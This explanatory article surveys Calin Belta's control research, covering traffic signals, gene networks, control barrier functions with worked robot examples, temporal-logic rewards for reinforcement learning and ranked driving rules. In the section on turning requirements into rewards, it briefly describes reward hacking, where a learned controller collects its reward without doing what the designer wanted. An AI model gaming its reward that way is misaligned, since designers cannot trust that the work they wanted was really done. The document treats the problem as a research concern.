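The solving time can still grow exponentially with the number of 0-or-1 unknowns, and Belta and Sadraddini warn that it is unpredictable and that some problems that look easy take far too long. The loss of feedback is a more serious drawback. The older method returns a controller for every point in its starting regions, but optimization returns a schedule of inputs for one starting point, and a gust of wind can make that schedule wrong. If the computer is fast enough, it can measure the state and solve the problem again at every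 step, but the machine may drift into a state from which no solution exists. The review concludes that "no satisfying solution has been provided in the literature so far" for the feedback problem.

Some systems have a structure that makes controllers easier to compute. In uncongested traffic, for example, extra cars now never mean fewer cars later. Sadraddini, Belta and colleagues used this property to control the signals in a simulated network of 84 road links. Dividing the traffic on each link into just light and heavy would have produced a grid of 2⁸⁴ regions, about 2 × 10²⁵. Their optimization problem had 5,981 unknowns, of which 1,236 had to be 0 or 1, and the computer solved it in 8.6 seconds. The solution was a set of traffic conditions within which the signals could always keep the network, so a solution always existed when the computer planned again at each step. In the simulation,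 the signals met all the requirements, which included keeping fewer than 100 vehicles on a bridge and regularly stopping all the traffic approaching one junction so that pedestrians could cross diagonally. Because the calculation relied on this property of traffic, its speed is weak evidence of how quickly controllers can be computed for machines in general.

### Traffic signals and living cells

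Congested traffic lacks that property, because a full street holds back the cars behind it, including those that want to turn elsewhere. Coogan, Arcak and Belta (2016), in *Formal Methods for Control of Traffic Flow*, model each street by the number of vehicles on it. The flow out of a street is the number of cars ready to leave or the number that the streets ahead have room for, whichever is smaller. An extra car can therefore increase the flow on one street and reduce it on another, but the direction of each effect is known from the road layout. This lets the computer bound where a whole region of traffic states can go in one time step by evaluating a function at two extreme points, however many streets there are. The bound may include moves that real traffic cannot make. A controller that handles all of them still works on the model, but the computer may miss some controllers that exist.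 The method reduces the computation for each region, but the number of regions still grows with the number of streets. The article is a tutorial. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society, the 2017 award went to a different paper, *Traffic Network Control from Temporal Logic Specifications*.

Belta's biological research began with models of biomolecular networks and later used temporal logic as well. In 2008, Grégory Batt, Belta and Ron Weiss published a way to check gene networks against temporal logic when the networks' parameters are uncertain. Yordanov and colleagues moved from checking networks to controlling them, using a model of the genetic toggle switch, a circuit of two genes whose proteins suppress each other. Left alone, the circuit settles with one protein high and the other low, or the reverse. They computed inputs that make it alternate between these two states without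 both proteins ever being high, or both low, at the same time. The inputs worked from 28 of the model's 36 regions. This work was done in simulation, but a 2019 project with stem-cell biologists included laboratory experiments. The team used a simulated colony to choose how to suppress two genes so that human stem cells would arrange themselves in a desired pattern, and the living colonies matched the predictions. The 2024 organoid project is more ambitious and targets whole networks of neurons.

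## Safety guarantees for robots that learn and cars that drive themselves

By 2019 Belta's group was also using control barrier functions (CBFs), which need neither a grid of regions nor a schedule of future inputs. A CBF handles a simpler kind of requirement, that the state stay inside a given set, and needs only a small calculation at each moment. The calculation can correct the inputs that any controller sends to a machine, even if the controller is a neural network that nobody fully understands, so CBFs suit machines that learn.

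Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, trace barrier functions back to optimization theory and credit other researchers with adapting them for control. Belta is sometimes wrongly credited with introducing control barrier functions. The paper's own contribution concerns machines whose inputs affect safety only indirectly, such as a car that can change its speed immediately but not its position.

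### A robot and a wall

A CBF is a function h of the state that is non-negative wherever the system is safe. The controller may use any input that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge of the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so a system that starts safe stays safe. For h to qualify as a CBF, every safe state must have at least one available input that meets the condition.

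Take a robot at position x on a line, with a wall at x = 10. Let h = 10 − x, the distance to the wall, and let α(h) = h. If the input u is the robot's speed, then dh/dt = −u and the condition becomes

u ≤ 10 − x

The robot may move at speeds up to 6 when x = 4, but only up to 1 when x = 9. If its usual controller outputs a speed of 5 at x = 7, a safety filter lowers it to 3, the closest permitted value. If the controller outputs 2, the filter changes nothing. For most of the models that engineers use, finding the closest permitted input is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second.

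However, motors and brakes set acceleration. If u is the acceleration and v the speed, then dh/dt = −v, which does not contain u, so the condition does not limit the controller's input. Xiao and Belta met this problem in adaptive cruise control, where a car must keep a minimum distance from the car ahead; the wall example is the case where the car ahead is stationary.

Their high-order CBF applies the condition twice. The first application defines a new function

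h₁ = dh/dt + h = 10 − x − v

and the robot stays safe as long as h₁ stays non-negative. The rate of change of h₁ is −v − u, which does contain the input. Applying the condition to h₁ gives

u ≤ 10 − x − 2v

At x = 2 and v = 3, the robot may accelerate at up to 2. At x = 6 and v = 4, it must brake at 4 or harder. Both h and h₁ must be non-negative at the start, because no choice of α can keep the robot safe if it is already touching the wall and moving towards it. If a machine's input appears only in the third derivative or later, the engineer repeats the step.

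The exponential CBF, an earlier tool described in detail in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), also worked for any number of derivatives. It corresponds to the special case of Xiao and Belta's method in which every α is a straight line through zero. Xiao and Belta also allowed curves, and the results of their cruise-control simulations depended heavily on whether α was a square root, a line or a parabola.

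### When the brakes are too weak

The proof applies only to the model, so a robot on a wet floor may slide into the wall even though its controller satisfies the condition. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) lists perfect models of the robot and its surroundings among the assumptions that do not hold in practice.

Limits on the input cause trouble even when the model is right. Suppose the robot at x = 6 and v = 4 can brake at no more than 3. The condition requires 4, so the filter has no permitted input, although braking at 3 would stop the robot after about 2.7 units, well short of the wall. If the robot can brake at no more than 1, it needs 8 units to stop and will crash, yet the supposedly safe set includes this state because h and h₁ are both non-negative.

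In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) call this the main limitation of high-order CBFs. Max Cohen is Belta's former student. The team tested several methods on a simulated race car whose acceleration was limited to 1 metre per second squared. The high-order CBF's safe set included many states from which the car could not stay safe. They also point out that no general formula exists for finding a CBF.

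Xiao and Belta proposed scaling α down as a partial remedy. If the first step uses h/2 instead of h, the robot must keep its speed below (10 − x)/2. From x = 0 onwards, the condition then never requires braking harder than 2.5, compared with 10 before, so brakes with a maximum of 3 are enough. The drawback is that the robot approaches more slowly.

### Turning a requirement into a reward

A CBF only rules out inputs, so another controller has to propose them. Belta's group often used reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. If the designer chooses the reward poorly, the controller may collect it without doing what the designer wanted, a problem called reward hacking. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, add that learned controllers are hard to interpret and often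 fail in situations unlike their training.

Temporal logic can supply the reward because some of its formulas can be satisfied to a greater or lesser degree. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies to real-valued measurements and puts time limits on the operators. For example, F[2,5] φ means that φ holds at some moment between 2 and 5 seconds. The robustness of a formula measures by how much a signal satisfies it or, if negative, violates it. Under the rules Tumova and colleagues give, the robustness of a single inequality is its margin, "and" and "always" take the smallest value, "or" and "eventually" take the largest, and "not" reverses the sign.

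Suppose a robot must always stay at least 1 metre from people, and three readings put the nearest person at 3, 1.2 and 2 metres. The margins are 2, 0.2 and 1, and the robustness is the smallest of these, 0.2. If the second reading had been 0.7, the robustness would have been −0.3. If the robot must also get at least 2.5 metres away at some point, the margins for that requirement are 0.5, −1.3 and −0.5, and its robustness is the largest of these, 0.5. The robustness of both requirements together is the smaller of the two results, 0.2.

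In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016), Li, Vasile and Belta wrote tasks in truncated linear temporal logic, a version of LTL with a robustness measure, and used robustness as the reward. A Baxter robot trained this way learned to place toast. In simulation, their controllers learned faster than controllers trained with hand-written rewards and ended up with higher robustness. The higher robustness is less impressive than it sounds, because only their controllers had trained on that measure.

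### Two robots make a hot dog

The robustness of a whole formula depends on everything the robot did, so it gives little guidance about which action to improve. Xiao Li, Zachary Serlin, Guang Yang and Belta solved this in *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning* (*Science Robotics*, 2019) by converting the formula into an automaton and rewarding the robot at every step.

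Their task involved two robots. A Jaco arm with seven joints had to turn on the grill, put a sausage on it, return to its home position, wait five minutes, put the sausage in a bun, apply ketchup, turn off the grill and return to its home position again. A Baxter robot had to serve the hot dog, but only after detecting both a finished hot dog and a customer, represented by a green plate in the serving area.

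Each arrow in the automaton carries a condition, such as "the gripper is open and at the sausage". At every step, the computer calculates the robustness of each condition on the arrows leading out of the current state and uses the highest value as the reward. The reward therefore rises as the gripper nears the sausage. Once the robot meets the condition, the automaton moves to its next state and the reward switches to the next part of the recipe.

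The researchers also wrote general facts as formulas, for instance that a gripper cannot be open and closed at once. Combining these formulas with the task removed impossible transitions from the automaton, and the same formulas can be reused for other tasks.

Some arrows lead to trap states, from which the robot can no longer complete the task. The researchers turned the conditions on those arrows into CBF constraints, such as staying inside a box and outside an ellipsoid around the grill. Whenever the learned action would break a constraint, the computer added the smallest correction that made the action safe. It did so both after training and during it, when a robot learning by trial and error will try bad actions.

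All the training took place in simulation, and the real robots then carried out the learned behaviour without further training. This worked partly because the learned controllers produced only paths for the robots' hands, not the motion of their joints. A motion-capture system in the laboratory also made perception easy by tracking most of the objects. The experiment shows that the parts work together on real hardware, but it is little evidence that they would work in a kitchen where the robot has to find the sausage itself.

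The guarantee covers only the safety requirements. The method does not prove that the robot will finish the hot dog, and the researchers did not verify the learned controller. They call the approach interpretable because a person can read the task and see where the reward comes from, but the network that chooses the actions is still opaque.

Li and colleagues argue that a readable reward brings the system's objectives closer to what people intend and makes reward hacking less likely. This is plausible, since a designer can spot a missing condition more easily in a formula than in hand-tuned numbers. But a readable formula can still be wrong. For example, Kloetzer and Belta's 2006 formula for visiting three regions in order did not enforce the order.

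The Brink (2020), Boston University's news site, reported that Belta saw the hot-dog experiment as a proof of concept and hoped to apply the framework to other complex tasks, such as autonomous driving. According to his website, his group now aims to make control and machine learning systems "safe and interpretable".

The National Science Foundation funded a follow-up project from October 2020. In *A Formal Methods Approach to Safe, Composable, and Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Belta told the foundation that four things are difficult in reinforcement learning: expressing a complex task as an objective, ensuring safety, transferring what a robot has learned to new tasks, and dividing a task among robots that learn separately. The hot-dog study had addressed the first two. For the others, Belta (2021) proposed building new skills from learned ones without more training, and splitting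 a team's specification into a separate one for each robot.

### Traffic rules in order of importance

A self-driving car sometimes cannot obey every rule. If a parked van blocks the lane, for example, the car cannot get past without crossing the line. A controller that treats all rules as absolute has no solution here, and one that adds up penalties for broken rules might trade a pedestrian's safety for a smoother ride.

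With Xiao and colleagues at Motional, the driverless-car company, Belta ranked the rules by priority. The computer first looks for a way to satisfy all of them. If it finds none, it relaxes the least important rules first and tries again. In the example, the car could cross the line but would still have to keep its distance from pedestrians. The method guarantees that the car follows the ranking as far as the model allows, but people choose the ranking, and the method cannot establish whether it is a good one.

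Two patents that name Belta as an inventor concern how to judge a car's driving. *Scoring autonomous vehicle trajectories using reasonable crowd data* describes collecting people's judgements of trajectories and training a model to predict how reasonable a new trajectory would seem. *Scenario-based behavior specification and validation* covers testing a car's behaviour against rules in set driving scenarios. The first patent differs from the rest of Belta's work in relying on opinion rather than proof. Opinion may suit questions on which the law is often vague, such as how closely to follow a cyclist, but a trajectory that looks reasonable to a crowd can still be dangerous.

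### Learning how cautious to be

Belta co-wrote two 2023 books that cover much of this work: *Safe Autonomy with Control Barrier Functions*, with Xiao and Christos Cassandras, and *Adaptive and Learning-Based Control of Safety-Critical Systems*, with Cohen. A later summary of the same federal project lists both books among its publications, along with a paper by Cohen and Belta on using CBFs to keep a machine safe while it explores.

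Choosing α remained a problem. With a steep α, a robot may need to brake harder than it can, and with a shallow one it moves very slowly. BarrierNet, which Xiao developed with colleagues at MIT, makes the safety filter the last layer of a neural network and learns the scaling of α during training. Training requires examples of safe inputs, which are hard to obtain for complicated tasks.

Liu, Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025) removed the need for examples in *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*. One network sets the scaling from the robot's starting point, a second proposes inputs, and a third adjusts the scaling as the robot moves. The networks train together to maximise a single robustness value that combines completing the task, respecting the input limits, and always leaving the filter a permitted input.

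The tasks are STL formulas with deadlines. A CBF can enforce these formulas if its safe set shrinks over time. Suppose a robot is 6 metres from the centre of a target with a radius of 1 metre, and has to reach the target within 2 seconds. The safe set could be a disc with the same centre, whose radius starts at 7 metres and shrinks by 3 metres a second. If the robot stays inside the disc, it will be in the target at the deadline.

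In the main simulation, a robot had to reach one region within 2 seconds and another between 2 and 5 seconds, while avoiding two obstacles. The group's earlier method, which kept the scaling fixed during each run, reached a robustness of about 0.45. Letting the scaling vary raised this to 0.6, and also training for a permitted input raised it to 0.7. Several of the ten sample paths from the earlier method crossed an obstacle, as did several from a plain neural network, but none from the two new versions did. A fifth controller, with no learning, missed the second region, but its scaling was chosen randomly, which makes it a weak comparison.

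The theorem behind the method guarantees that the robot completes its task only if the filter always has a permitted input, which training encourages but does not ensure. The proof also assumes that the controller acts continuously, whereas the simulated one updated ten times a second. Liu and colleagues attribute the fifth controller's failure to the gap between updates. They leave this problem to future work, along with disturbances and errors in the model. They tested the method only in simulations of a robot moving in two dimensions.

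The method also handles only part of STL, without "or", "until" or nested operators, so it cannot express the requirement that a delivery robot keep returning to its charger. Das, Choudhury and Jagtap (2025) have since built CBFs for the whole language in *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*. They use a tube through space and time within which every path satisfies the formula.

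Belta's 2026 work with Yi-Hsuan Chen and others concerns the shape of the robot. Engineers often model robots and obstacles as circles or ellipses because the distance between them is then a smooth function. This approximation treats some empty space as occupied. A rectangular robot 4 metres long and 1 metre wide needs a circle more than 4 metres across, so its controller would keep it out of a 2-metre gap that it could drive straight through.

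Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Signed-Distance Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski Operations for Safe Navigation*, compute the exact distance between polygons instead. They shrink the robot to a point and enlarge each obstacle by the robot's shape at its current orientation. The distance is positive when the robot and obstacle are apart and negative when they overlap, so the controller can also move a robot out of a collision. Because polygons have corners, the distance does not change smoothly everywhere, so they use a version of CBFs that allows for this. They test the method on a robot that slides without turning, then on models of a wheeled robot avoiding one or several obstacles and recovering from an unsafe start.

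The exact calculation also revealed a problem that cruder calculations had hidden. A wheeled robot cannot move sideways, and with some body shapes it can get stuck near an obstacle, where it is safe but cannot reach its goal.
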